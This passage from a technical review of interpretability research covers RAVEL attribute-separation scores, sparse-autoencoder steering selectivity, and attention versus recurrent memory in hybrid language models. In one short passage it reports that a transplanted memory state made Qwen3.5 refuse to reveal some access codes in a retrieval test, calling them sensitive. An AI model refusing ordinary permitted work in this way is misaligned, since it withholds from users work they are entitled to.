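In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) turned this kind of search into a benchmark for separability. They used Llama2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and five types of entity: cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each entity has at least four attributes. A city, for example, has a country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone.

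The intervention site is the residual stream at the last token of the entity's name. In a prompt such as "Paris is in the continent of", this vector does not depend on the words after "Paris", which specify the attribute to predict. It could therefore contain all the attributes that a later question might need.

Let F be the part of the vector that a method has picked out for attribute A, and m the number of attributes. The experimenter transplants F from a donor entity and asks about every attribute in turn. The scores are

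Cause(A) = share of questions about A that get the donor's answer

Iso(A) = (1/(m − 1)) × Σ over B ≠ A of (share of questions about B that still get the recipient's answer)

Disentangle(A) = ½ (Cause(A) + Iso(A))

Suppose the recipient is Paris, the donor is Tokyo and F is meant to carry the country. The last column is an invented result.

| Attribute | Tokyo's value | Right answer after the swap | Model's answer |
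|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Japan | Japan | Japan |
| Continent | Asia | Europe | Europe |
| Language | Japanese | French | Japanese |
| Latitude | 36 | 49 | 49 |
| Longitude | 140 | 2 | 2 |
| Time zone | Asia/Tokyo | Europe/Paris | Europe/Paris |

Cause is 1 because the country changed. Iso is 4/5 because four of the other five attributes survived, and the Disentangle score is 0.9.

Some donor sentences come from Wikipedia and only mention the city, as in "Tokyo is a large city", so a transplant from one of them can't succeed by copying an answer the model had already computed.

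The baseline score is about 50 per cent. A method that changes nothing gets an Iso of 1 and a Cause of 0, and one that completely turns Paris into Tokyo gets roughly the reverse.

### Neurons, sparse features and learned directions

Huang and colleagues compared several ways of choosing F. One method learns a mask over whole neurons, using the same training signal as distributed alignment search. This allows a fairly direct comparison between neurons and rotated directions, like the one Saha and colleagues made in recurrent networks.

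Another uses a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a longer list of numbers, called features, and then rebuilds the vector from them. In its simplest form it computes

f = max(0, Eh + c)

ĥ = Df + d

where training sets E, D, c and d to make ĥ close to h while keeping the sum of the features small. Most features are therefore zero or close to it for any given input. Nobody labels the features in advance. The hope is that this pressure will give each concept a feature of its own, which would make the list of features a privileged decomposition. The SAE in *RAVEL* turned 4,096 activations into 16,384 features, and a classifier then selected the ones that best predicted each attribute.

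Ordinary distributed alignment search trains W only to change the target attribute, so nothing discourages it from taking other attributes along. Huang and colleagues therefore added a multi-task version, which minimizes

L = L_cause(A) + (1/(m − 1)) × Σ over B ≠ A of L_iso(B)

The first term is small if the model gives the donor's answer about A, and the others are small if it gives the recipient's answers about everything else. They trained a multi-task mask over neurons in the same way.

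These are the Disentangle scores, in per cent, averaged over the five entity types. One test used entities that were not in the training data, and the other used entities from the training data with new prompts.

| What the experimenter swaps | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| SAE features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Neurons, single-task | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Neurons, multi-task | 53.7 | 53.9 |
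| Learned directions, single-task | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Learned directions, multi-task | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Learned directions beat neurons under both kinds of training, and multi-task training helped them more than it helped neurons. The SAE did no better than leaving the model unchanged. For unseen cities, its average Iso was 82 per cent but its average Cause was only 24 per cent, so it mostly left both the target and the other concepts unchanged. The comparison is a little unfair to the SAE, because it was trained without examples of the desired answers and its reconstruction is imperfect, while a rotation loses no information.

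The separate scores for unseen cities show what the multi-task objective bought and what it cost.

| Attribute | Single-task Cause | Single-task Iso | Multi-task Cause | Multi-task Iso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 83.8 | 30.1 | 65.6 | 82.7 |
| Continent | 86.4 | 67.3 | 69.2 | 92.1 |
| Language | 74.0 | 36.3 | 51.7 | 86.4 |
| Latitude | 63.2 | 52.7 | 47.6 | 91.4 |
| Longitude | 56.6 | 50.3 | 46.0 | 93.1 |
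| Time zone | 74.0 | 71.0 | 62.4 | 92.9 |

Swapping the country preserved the other attributes less than a third of the time with single-task training and more than four-fifths of the time with multi-task training, although the country changed less often with multi-task training. For most attributes, the model's state was more separable than the single-task result had suggested. That result was low partly because the single-task training objective did not penalize changes to the other attributes.

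There was a similar tradeoff in the number of directions, since swapping more of them generally raised Cause but lowered Iso. Iso also varied by layer, rising from about 0.5 to 0.8 between layers 8 and 16 for the multi-task country subspace.

### Which attributes resisted separation

Even under multi-task training, a city's country stayed coupled with its language, and its latitude with its longitude. Huang and colleagues found the same coupled pairs with all five of their supervised methods. Language and continent, however, could be separated.

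The high Iso scores for latitude and longitude are compatible with this because Iso is an average over five attributes. An Iso of 91.4 for latitude means a total loss of 43 points across the five. If all of that loss fell on longitude, longitude would have changed in 43 per cent of runs, while latitude itself changed in only 47.6 per cent. Two attributes can therefore change together nearly every time even when the average is high, so testing whether a particular pair is separable requires results for that pair.

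It isn't clear why latitude and longitude are hard to separate. They are less correlated than country and continent, but both are numbers from the same range, so a search for one may also pick up the other. Alternatively, the model may store something closer to a place on a map than to two coordinates.

Some of the other coupling comes from the questions. Many time zone names begin with a continent, such as "Asia/Tokyo", so we should expect changing the continent to change the start of the answer. A country also determines its continent, so if a model places Paris in Asia after its country is changed to Japan, the Iso score drops even though the inference is sound. This is the same problem as with correlated beliefs.

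Verbs had the worst results. With single-task training, swapping the past tense of an unseen verb gave the donor's past tense 92 per cent of the time, but the other attributes survived only 12 per cent of the time. With multi-task training, the others survived 88 per cent of the time, but the past tense changed in only about 1 per cent of runs. So the swap tended to change either all of the verb's attributes or none of them. The vector probably holds the word itself, and the model works out "walked" and "walks" from it later. If so, this site has no separate past tense to transplant.

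### Do later benchmarks agree?

Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) introduced a broader test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*), with four tasks and five models. Distributed alignment search again performed best at finding causal variables, and SAE features were no better than plain neurons.

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, compare some of the benchmark's scores with those of their newer method, which divides activation space into thousands of regions, each with a centre and ten directions of variation around it. They tested it on three *RAVEL* attributes and on multiple-choice questions, where the variable is the position of the right answer. The scores are accuracies in per cent.

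| Model and variable | SAE features | Neurons | Learned directions | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, continent | 71.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 | 85.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, language | 58.9 | 58.0 | 69.7 | 64.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, country | 56.1 | 65.0 | 67.7 | 60.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, answer position | 64.9 | 82.1 | 92.0 | 80.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, continent | 70.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 | 81.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, language | 56.8 | 63.1 | 69.1 | 67.3 |
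| Llama-3.1-8B, country | 57.6 | 60.4 | 64.1 | 62.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, answer position | 65.6 | 75.0 | 91.7 | 70.5 |

Learned directions scored highest in six of the eight rows, and regions scored highest in the other two, both for continents. SAE features beat neurons in only two rows, by at most two points. The SAE and the regions both learn their parts without labels, but a supervised mask then picks which parts to swap, so these columns differ more in which parts can be swapped than in how much supervision they use. The results give little support to the idea that SAE features are the privileged parts of a language model.

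The regions do suggest that different variables take different forms. When Shafran and colleagues restricted the mask to the centres of the regions in Gemma, the scores for continent, language and country hardly changed, but the score for answer position fell from 80 to 39 per cent. The attributes of a place seem to depend on which region the vector is in, and the position of an answer on finer variation within a region.

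*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, the organizers' report on a later competition using the benchmark, credits nonlinear methods with substantial improvements in finding causal variables. These improvements are limited evidence about the models, because an unrestricted nonlinear map can separate almost anything.

### Features that look disentangled

Benchmarks like these give a method the target variable and examples of how it should behave. SAEs appeal to researchers mainly because they need neither. Researchers often look for an SAE feature that responds to a concept, then increase its activation to steer the model. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee et al., 2025) tested whether a feature that responds to only one concept also controls only that concept.

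They wrote a grammar that generates English sentences with four labelled concepts:

- voice, which is active or passive
- tense, which is present or past
- sentiment, which is positive, neutral or negative
- domain, which is news, science, fantasy or other

For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is in the active voice and present tense, has positive sentiment, and is about science. The grammar produced about 382,000 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences. Because the researchers controlled the mix of sentences, they could also make a disproportionate share of the science sentences in the training data positive and test whether the SAEs then failed to separate the two concepts.

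They trained several kinds of SAE on the activations of two fixed language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. For comparison, they trained probes to recognize each value of each concept. The probes were nearly perfect on their own concept and at chance on the others, so the activations contained information about each concept that a linear readout could separate.

The SAE features also looked good when judged by correlation. Two of the measures ask opposite questions. *Disentanglement* starts from a feature and measures whether it helps to predict only one concept. If P₁ to P₄ are the shares of the feature's importance that go to the four concepts, then

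D = 1 + Σ Pⱼ log₄ Pⱼ

D is 1 if all of a feature's importance goes to one concept and 0 if it is spread evenly across the concepts. A feature with shares of 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0 scores about 0.77. *Completeness* uses the same calculation to measure whether a single feature predicts a given concept.

Disentanglement was high for every kind of SAE, meaning that most features responded to one concept. Completeness was low, because each concept was spread over many features. To find out how many, Mueller and colleagues limited the number of features a probe could use, then raised the limit. Accuracy generally levelled off at about ten features, although it was still rising there for the simplest kind of SAE. In the terms used for neurons, each concept was distributed over several features, but different concepts mostly had different features.

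### Steering one concept and measuring the rest

From these results, Mueller and colleagues predicted that steering would be selective, moving the target concept but not the others. If it failed, they expected it to move the target too little, because one feature out of ten might not be enough.

For each value of each concept, they chose the feature that correlated with it best. They set this feature to five times its highest activation on the training sentences and rebuilt the vector, adding back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct so that only the chosen feature differed. A probe on the model's final layer measured how far the log-odds of every value had moved.

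Let Δ(i→j) be the change in the log-odds of value j after steering the top feature for value i. The two scores are

selectivity of i = |Δ(i→i)| / Σⱼ |Δ(i→j)|

independence of i = |Δ(i→i)| / Σⱼ |Δ(j→i)|

where j runs over the values of the other concepts. Steering towards science should reduce the log-odds of fantasy, so neither score counts this as a side effect. Selectivity is high if the science feature moves little besides the domain. Independence is high if the features for other concepts don't move science.

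A selectivity of 0.25 means that the side effects add up to four times the intended effect. For science, the sum has seven terms (two voices, two tenses and three sentiments), so each moved on average 4/7, or about 57 per cent, as far as science did. A feature that moved everything equally would score 1/7, or 0.14. The sum somewhat overstates the side effects, because a single shift in tense can count twice, once as a move towards the past and once as a move away from the present.

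These are the average scores when science and positive sentiment were almost uncorrelated in the SAE's training data. A Top-K SAE keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features for each input. A shift SAE learns from the differences between pairs of sentences.

| Kind of SAE | Pythia independence | Pythia selectivity | Gemma independence | Gemma selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
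| Top-K | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Shift | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

Even the best average independence score was 0.84, so the side effects together exceeded the intended effect. Some individual features did much better. The highest score for any concept was 1.67, meaning the intended effect was two-thirds larger than all the side effects combined. This method could therefore control some concepts selectively, but not most.

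Training the SAEs on data in which science and positive sentiment had a correlation of 0.9 did not consistently reduce their selectivity. The Top-K SAE's selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53 on Pythia but rose from 0.45 to 0.67 on Gemma. Average selectivity ranged from 0.23 to 0.84 across all settings.

### Effects that add up without being separate

To test whether the features interfere with each other inside the model, Mueller and colleagues steered two features in the same run and compared the result with the sum of their separate effects. They used five steering strengths, from a tenth of each feature's maximum activation to five times the maximum, and measured the effects in log-odds because additivity depends on the scale of measurement.

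The sums predicted the joint effects almost perfectly. R², the share of the variation the prediction explains, was between 0.98 and 1.00 in all 24 combinations of model, SAE, training data and target. The features hardly interacted, but steering them was still not selective.

There is no contradiction, as a small example shows. Suppose that two features change the log-odds of science and positive sentiment by these amounts:

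feature 1: (+2, +1)  and  feature 2: (+1, +2)

both together: (+3, +3)

The effects add exactly, so the interaction is zero, but each feature affects both concepts. Additivity lets an experimenter predict the combined effect of two interventions. A test for interaction can't measure selectivity, which is whether a single intervention changes only the concept it targets.

Near-perfect additivity is also less surprising than it sounds. An SAE rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum, so steering one feature adds a multiple of a fixed direction to the residual stream, and steering two adds both. The effects can fail to add only if later layers respond nonlinearly. Mueller and colleagues trained the shift SAEs on the final layer, where the linear probe is also applied, so the results had to be additive and the shift SAEs scored 1.00 every time. The other SAEs worked on a middle layer, so their additivity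 is a real finding about how the models respond.

Additivity might even help to restore separate control. If the effects in the example also grow in proportion to the strength of steering, then adding feature 1 at two-thirds strength and subtracting feature 2 at one-third strength gives

⅔ (2, 1) − ⅓ (1, 2) = (1, 0)

which moves science and leaves sentiment alone. The two concepts are coupled if the experimenter may push only one feature at a time, and separable if combinations are allowed. Mueller and colleagues did not test such combinations. Their results therefore count against the common practice of steering with a single feature, and say much less about whether the model itself entangles the four concepts.

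### Probes, outputs and the choice of feature

This experiment measures side effects as changes in the output of probes on the final layer, which may differ from changes in the text the model writes. Mueller and colleagues checked on ordinary sentences that the probes were accurate and didn't confuse the concepts. But setting a feature to five times its maximum can produce activity that no sentence produces. A probe may respond to such activity even if the model's next words don't depend on it, or fail to respond to activity that does affect those words.

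The paper includes a few samples of generated text. Gemma normally continued "Once upon a time," with a story about a box of pencils. When steered towards science, it wrote about a girl with congenital heart disease. When the SAE was trained on data in which science and positive sentiment always occurred together, the girl was also "brave". These samples suggest that the probes were detecting a real effect, but there are far too few to show how often steering towards science changes the tense or sentiment of the model's writing.

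The main experiment may also have steered the wrong features. It used features chosen for detecting a concept in the input, but Mueller and colleagues cite earlier work by Arad and colleagues, who found that these are almost entirely different from the features that control the concept in the output. This might explain the poor selectivity.

To check, they repeated the experiment with a different rule for choosing features. They calculated how strongly the final probe's reading of a concept depended on each feature, multiplied this gradient by the feature's activation, and took the feature with the highest average. Steering these features moved the target much further. Selectivity and independence were generally slightly lower, but the effects of two features still added almost perfectly.

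This makes it less likely that a poor choice of feature explains the result, but doesn't rule it out. The new rule selects for the largest effect on the target and ignores side effects, as the single-task search in *RAVEL* does. In *RAVEL*, penalizing side effects during training raised Iso for a city's country from 30 to 83 per cent. A search with a similar penalty might find more selective controls for tense or sentiment. Linear probes could already tell the four concepts apart, so such a search is worth trying before concluding that the models can't change them separately.

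## Attention memory and recurrent memory in hybrid language models

In the experiments so far, researchers usually had to choose which units, directions or features to swap, and a different choice might have given a different answer. *Hybrid* language models are already divided into attention layers and recurrent layers, which store information about earlier text in different forms. Researchers can therefore test which memory a fact passes through without first searching for units, directions or features.

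### Two ways to carry the past

For the current token's query q, an attention head outputs

o = Σ aₛvₛ, with aₛ proportional to exp(q · kₛ)

where the sum runs over the tokens so far, kₛ and vₛ are the cached key and value of token s, and the weights aₛ add up to 1 (a scaling constant aside). Each token keeps its own entry, so a query that matches one key much better than the rest gets back almost exactly that token's value.

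A recurrent layer keeps matrices of fixed size. Qwen3.5, a family of hybrids from Alibaba, uses a design called Gated DeltaNet, in which each head updates its matrix S at every token:

S̄ = αSₜ₋₁

Sₜ = S̄ + β(v − S̄k)kᵀ

The output is Sₜq. The number α makes old content fade, and β sets how strongly the head writes. The bracketed term is the difference between the new value and what the matrix currently returns for that key. ROME makes a similar correction to a weight matrix when it edits a fact, but here the network itself corrects its state at every token.

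If α and β are both 1 and keys have length 1, the newest pair always reads back exactly. Older pairs may not. Suppose the matrix holds one pair, (k₁, v₁), and the head then writes (k₂, v₂). Reading with the old key now gives

S₂k₁ = (1 − c²)v₁ + cv₂

where c is the cosine of the angle between the keys. Perpendicular keys leave the old value intact, but with c = 0.6 the result is 0.64v₁ + 0.6v₂, which is nearly an even blend of the two. Keys with 128 entries, as in Qwen3.5, can have at most 128 perpendicular directions, so a long text is bound to cause some blending.

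The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 has 24 recurrent layers and 8 attention layers. Its recurrent matrices hold about 12.6 million numbers however long the text is. Every token adds 16,384 numbers to the key-value cache, so the cache holds more than the recurrent matrices after 768 tokens.

Outside the attention and recurrent layers, the model processes each token separately. When a question follows a story, information from the story can therefore reach the question only through the attention cache or the recurrent state, which includes a short buffer of each recurrent layer's latest inputs. This division is privileged because the model reads and writes the two memories by different rules. Since it also covers every route, the two memories are a nearly ideal choice of X and Y for the crossed design.

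### What fails without attention

Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, removed attention heads from three hybrid models (two sizes of RecurrentGemma and one Jamba model). They hid a sentence about eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park among essays, in prompts of up to 4,096 tokens, and asked each model to find it. In each attention layer, they kept the heads whose attention was most concentrated on a few tokens and set the output of the others to zero.

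With no attention heads left, all three models scored 0 per cent on retrieval, even when attention worked normally until the model began to answer. Repeating the context and the question, which can help purely recurrent models, made no difference. Michalak and Abreu also report that keeping 15 per cent of the heads preserved near-perfect retrieval and 84 per cent of performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. They conclude that retrieval depends exclusively on attention.

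The result for zero heads is clear, but the other figures are inconsistent. The reduced Jamba model scored only six points below the intact one on MMLU. If those six points were the missing 16 per cent, the intact model would have scored 37.5, yet removing all its attention lowered its score by about 42 points. The 15 per cent corresponds to 5 of the 32 heads in each layer, but elsewhere the paper reports that Jamba's retrieval declines below 27 heads and drops to zero at 6. It seems safe to conclude that some heads matter far more than others, but not to rely on the exact share.

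Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, removed a much smaller part of the model. MMLU scores only the letter of the chosen answer, so a model has to identify the right answer and also find the letter printed beside it. The paper describes two kinds of head that find the letter. A *gather* head condenses each option into the last token of its line, and a later *aggregate* head picks out the summary of the right option at the end of the prompt.

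In the hybrid model Zamba2-7B, blocking what nine attention heads contribute to the prompt's final token reduced MMLU accuracy from 64.3 to 34.9 per cent, where guessing would give 25. These heads were chosen because they were especially important for MMLU. Accuracy stayed at about 70 per cent on tests of knowledge and common sense that score the full text of each answer rather than a letter.

This single dissociation shows that the letter depends on those heads and that the knowledge tests don't. Recurrent layers can do the same work, which a single dissociation can't rule out. Bick and colleagues found gather and aggregate steps in Falcon-Mamba-7B, which has no attention. A pruned version that kept only four recurrent channels in its last two layers still scored 52 per cent on MMLU.

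Recurrent layers seem to be worse at the aggregate step because they spread their weight over neighbouring tokens. To test this, Bick and colleagues built a recurrent version of Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary transformer, by training a recurrent substitute for each layer separately. The recurrent version scored 33 per cent on MMLU, compared with 67 for the original. Restoring the original attention layer 17 raised the score to 50, and restoring just one head from that layer raised it to 44. Restoring most other layers made little difference or lowered the score. So hybrids probably use attention for this step because attention is better at it.

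### A crossover between two kinds of loss

Showing that the memories do different work requires damaging the recurrent layers as well and finding that a different ability suffers. Lee, Singh and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3.5 in *Balancing Memory Pathways*. They removed either all the attention layers or all the recurrent layers, then measured how much worse the model predicted the right text in two tests. These were retrieval, in which the answer is somewhere in the prompt, and ordinary language modelling on books. The table gives the increase in negative log-likelihood, so larger numbers mean more damage.

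| Removed | Retrieval | Language modelling |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layers | 5.3 | 1.3 |
| Recurrent layers | 1.5 | 3.7 |

(The paper prints the second pair as "1.3 vs. 3.7" straight after naming the recurrent layers. The 3.7 must be theirs, since the same sentence gives them the larger effect.)

State-trace analysis can test whether one shared resource could explain these numbers. If it could, the loss on language modelling would move in only one direction as the loss on retrieval grew. The loss on retrieval grows from 0 in the intact model to 1.5 without the recurrent layers and 5.3 without the attention layers, but the loss on language modelling rises from 0 to 3.7 and then falls to 1.3. At least two things must therefore vary. The number of layers removed can't explain the pattern either, because removing 8 attention layers hurt retrieval more than removing 24 recurrent ones.

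But each kind of damage hurt both tasks. If the losses are in natural logarithms, as is usual, even the smallest entry means that the right token became on average nearly four times less likely. The model therefore uses both kinds of layer for both tasks, in different proportions. The crossover also doesn't show where the model keeps any particular fact, because retrieval and language modelling are tasks rather than variables.

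### Letting only one memory carry the past

Removing a whole set of layers also removes their processing of the current sentence. Lee and colleagues therefore designed an intervention that leaves every layer running and cuts only the connection between earlier text and current text. They divide each prompt into two segments, such as a document and a question about it.

For the *recurrence-only* condition, they add a mask to the attention scores:

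M(t, s) = 0 if s ≤ t and both tokens are in the same segment, and −∞ otherwise

A score of −∞ becomes a weight of zero, so no token in the question can attend to the document. Attention still works within the document and within the question, and the recurrent state still passes from the document to the question.

For the *attention-only* condition, they change the recurrent update to

Sₜ = rₜAₜ(Sₜ₋₁) + wₜ

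where rₜ is 0 at the first token of the question and 1 everywhere else. Aₜ is what the layer normally does to its old state, and wₜ is the new token's contribution. In Gated DeltaNet, Aₜ(S) is αS(I − βkkᵀ) and wₜ is βvkᵀ, which together give the update above. The reset empties the recurrent memory at the boundary, while attention can still look back at the whole document.

They tested Qwen3.5-4B on about 8,200 questions from six datasets, with an average context of 84,000 tokens. The first row gives the released model's accuracy in per cent, and the other rows give its accuracy after three kinds of further training.

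| | Both memories | Attention only | Recurrence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 30.2 | 20.2 | 5.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.6 | 25.0 | 5.0 |
| Fine-tuning plus recurrence-only practice | 38.5 | 23.7 | 22.8 |
| Fine-tuning plus attention-only practice | 35.6 | 28.0 | 11.3 |

As released, the model kept two-thirds of its accuracy when it could access the document only through attention, and one-sixth, or 5.1 per cent accuracy, when it could access it only through the recurrent state. The recurrent state still mattered, since cutting it lowered accuracy by ten points. But the 5.1 per cent may not reflect any memory of the document, because a model without access to it can still guess some answers, especially in the one dataset that lists the options. A fourth condition with both memories cut would have helped to test this.

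Lee and colleagues also measured how much of its accuracy the released model kept with attention only on different types of question. It kept 63 per cent of its accuracy on questions whose answer appears word for word in the document and 46 per cent on the rest. It kept 60 per cent on questions that need one piece of evidence and 50 per cent on those that need several. They infer that attention is for finding exact details and the recurrent state is for combining information.

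That is plausible, but the split alone is weak evidence for it, because questions that need inference or several pieces of evidence are probably also harder. A convincing result would also show the opposite split with recurrence only, but accuracy there is 5 per cent, which leaves few correct answers to compare. The percentages also don't quite fit the main results, which give an overall share of 67 per cent (20.2 divided by 30.2). Every question either has its answer in the document or doesn't, so that share should lie between 46 and 63 per cent. Perhaps the two calculations average over the datasets differently.

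### Training can change which memory a model relies on

Ordinary fine-tuning on question answering improved accuracy with both memories and with attention alone, but left accuracy with recurrence alone unchanged. Similarly, in a text game called Quest, the success rate rose from 27.0 to 78.5 per cent with both memories and from 6.0 to 52.0 with attention alone, but only from 2.5 to 4.0 with recurrence alone. Before training, the agent needed both memories, since its success rates with each one alone add up to less than a third of its rate with both. Afterwards, attention alone was enough for most of the games it won.

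Lee and colleagues then added practice with the recurrent memory. For each training example they run the model a second time with the attention mask on, and minimize

L = L_both + 0.25 L_recurrence

They halved the number of training steps to keep total computation the same. Recurrence-only accuracy rose from 5.0 to 22.8 per cent, while attention-only accuracy fell by about one percentage point. Accuracy with both memories also improved, mostly on long documents. It rose from 24.4 to 33.7 per cent on questions about whole stories, but fell from 48.6 to 46.9 per cent on the short passages in the DROP dataset. In a second hybrid, Nemotron-H-4B, the average rose from 31.0 to 36.2 per cent.

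Training with the mask also seems to have created redundancy. The two single-memory scores now add up to 46.5 per cent, more than the 38.5 per cent the model scores with both memories. Assuming the model can answer with both memories any question it can answer with one, either memory alone is enough for at least 8 per cent of all questions. Removing attention from this model would give a very different impression from removing it from the released one, although the two have the same architecture and started with the same weights.

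Training with the recurrent state reset should teach the model to rely on attention, but the last row of the table shows that it more than doubled recurrence-only accuracy, from 5.0 to 11.3 per cent. The model had never trained with attention blocked, and Lee and colleagues hardly discuss the result. One explanation is that training with either memory cut off teaches a model to cope with a missing memory in general. If so, the original accuracy was low partly because the model hadn't trained with a missing memory, and not only because the recurrent state contained little information.

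They found a similar imbalance in a plain transformer that had a written summary of each document and 128 learned memory slots. To measure how much the model used each memory, they replaced it with one from an unrelated document, which amounts to a transplant from a random donor. Replacing the summary lowered accuracy by 11.4 points, while replacing the slots raised it by 2.4, so the model was getting nothing useful from the slots. After the model was trained to use each memory, replacing the slots lowered accuracy by 4.7 points, and replacing the summary still lowered it by 10.4.

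### Does the retrieved fact sit in the attention cache?

Attention and recurrent layers both read the residual stream and add to it, so an attention layer computes its keys and values from vectors that earlier recurrent layers have already changed. The failure of retrieval without attention is therefore not enough to show that the model stores the retrieved fact in attention. For example, a recurrent layer could combine the owner's name with something said a page earlier and write the result into the stream, and the next attention layer would store that result in its cache. Resetting the recurrent state at the question would not affect the cached result, even though the recurrent layer computed it.

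In one experiment, Michalak and Abreu switched off all attention in the smaller RecurrentGemma while it read the prompt, then switched it back on for the answer. Everything in the cache therefore came from recurrent layers and from processing each token separately. The model found the target sentence hidden in the prompt 68.8 per cent of the time, compared with 50.3 per cent when attention was left on throughout. This improvement suggests that the intact model wasn't doing the task very well. When they instead blocked attention to that sentence during the answer, retrieval fell to 3.7 per cent. This model therefore needed attention to look up the sentence while answering, but not to prepare the cache while reading the prompt.

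The experiment in Zamba2-7B has the same limit. Blocking what nine heads bring to the final token doesn't change what is stored about earlier tokens, so the experiment locates the last step of reading, not the storage. Recurrent memory can also depend on attention, because in the recurrence-only condition attention still works within the document and can shape what the recurrent layers store. Recurrent layers also help form the query that an attention head uses to search its cache, and the next section gives more direct evidence that they carry and respond to queries.

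Ablating attention heads also gives every later layer inputs unlike any it was trained on, as Michalak and Abreu acknowledge. Their results on GLUE, a set of simpler language tests, show the effect. Jamba lost about 7 points with no attention and about 9 with five heads left in each layer. If each head simply added to performance, keeping five should have been better than keeping none. Michalak and Abreu suggest that the remaining heads were passing on misleading information.

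The ablations therefore support the claim that these models, as trained, need attention at the time of the answer to look up an exact earlier phrase. Further evidence is needed to conclude that the cache alone holds the phrase, and a good way to get it is to replace a memory's contents with something else instead of removing them.

### Moving a memory into another model

Several groups in 2026 have tried to transfer a conversation from one language model to another without making the second model reread it. They do this for speed, but it requires filling each of the second model's memories from outside, so their work provides examples of memory transplants on a large scale.

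In *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models*, Kvedaras and Rasymas (2026) moved conversations between Qwen3.5-27B and the later Qwen3.8-27B. Both models have 48 recurrent layers and 16 attention layers, with identical shapes. The researchers translated the attention cache with a linear map for each layer and copied the recurrent states, with or without a small correction. The receiving model then answered about as well as if it had read the text itself, and it found an access code hidden in 128,000 tokens in all 12 attempts.

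When they emptied either memory and kept the other, the receiver never found the code. The failure with empty recurrent states isn't evidence that the code was stored there, or that retrieval needs more than attention, because emptying those states impaired the receiver so much that it would fail almost any test. It began 237 of 300 answers to ordinary questions about a passage by opening a new block of system instructions, as if no conversation were under way.

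A transfer between two less similar models, Kimi-VL and its relative Kimi-Linear, is more informative. Kimi-VL has only attention layers, while Kimi-Linear has 7 attention layers and 20 recurrent ones. An early version of the translator filled both of Kimi-Linear's memories well enough for it to hold a conversation, but didn't preserve the exact identity of individual tokens. The model typically got about 60 per cent of a code's digits right and seldom the whole code. Kvedaras and Rasymas then replaced parts of the translated memory with what Kimi-Linear stores when it processes the prompt itself. These are the shares of codes it recalled exactly, on 40 prompts.

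| Replaced with the model's own memory | Codes recalled |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13% |
| Attention layer 15 | 58% |
| Attention layer 19 | 100% |
| Attention layer 23 | 80% |
| All 20 recurrent layers | 3% |

This is much better evidence than the ablations that exact digits pass through attention, because both memories stay full and the model keeps working. The recurrent states in the last row came from reading the real digits, and they still didn't help. They could still contain some of the digits, since the blurred cache may have overridden them. Any one of three attention layers restored most of the codes, which suggests that the layers hold overlapping copies. Within attention, then, the code is localized in a few layers.

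The recurrent states also carry response habits. Qwen3.5 begins 32 per cent of its answers to questions about a passage with a stray space, and Qwen3.8 never does. After receiving Qwen3.5's states, Qwen3.8 began 28 per cent of its answers this way, and correcting the states removed the stray spaces. When Qwen3.5 received Qwen3.8's states, it refused to reveal 6 of 100 access codes, saying they were sensitive. Qwen3.8 sometimes refuses in this way, but Qwen3.5 never does without the transplant. Transplanting the whole memory moves the content of a conversation together with some of the source model's habits, so it can't show whether a smaller transplant would separate them.

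### What a package can't show

In *LatentPort*, Villani (2026) measured what the recurrent memory adds to the attention cache. The source model was Qwen3.5 4B and the receiver was Qwen3.5 9B, whose recurrent states have the same shape. The source read 4,096 tokens of a book, and the receiver then predicted the next 64, seeing the true token after each prediction. The table gives the receiver's average loss per token over 64 books.

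| What the larger model received | Loss |
|---|---|
| It read the book itself | 2.161 |
| Translated cache and translated recurrent package | 2.368 |
| Translated cache only | 3.115 |
| Nothing | 3.246 |
| Cache and package from the wrong book | 3.316 |

Adding the recurrent package to the cache lowered the loss by 0.747 and helped on all 64 books. The cache alone hardly helped. Memory from the wrong book was worse than empty memory, so the receiver was using information specific to the book, not merely benefiting from having its memory filled.

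This effect can't be credited entirely to the recurrent matrices, because the package also contains the buffer of each recurrent layer's latest inputs and the settings that indicate a previous state exists. Villani's installer can't activate the matrices or the buffer alone, and he says the contrast doesn't separate them. The cache-only condition also leaves the recurrent layers empty, which was enough to disrupt Qwen3.8 badly in the other transfer. Some of the 0.747 may therefore come from having a working model rather than from specific information stored in the matrices.

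The comparison also lacks a condition in which the receiver gets the package without the cache, so we can't tell whether the package is useful by itself or mainly allows the receiver to use the cache. With that condition, we could calculate the interaction between the two memories, as in the crossed design.

Villani trained a map to translate the matrices from the small model to the large one, which reduced their relative error against the large model's own matrices from 0.67 to 0.50. Surprisingly, in a second experiment, which varied how each part of the memory was transferred, translating the matrices gave a slightly higher loss than copying them unchanged. A state can therefore be closer to the receiving model's own without being more useful to it, so measuring the distance between two states can't replace running the model.

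None of these transfers gave the receiver the cache from one text and the recurrent state from another. The wrong-book control changed both memories at once, so it doesn't show which of them made the prediction worse. Crossing the two memories, as with the owner and the port, would keep both full and show which one supplied each fact.

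## Transplanting an intermediate answer between two prompts

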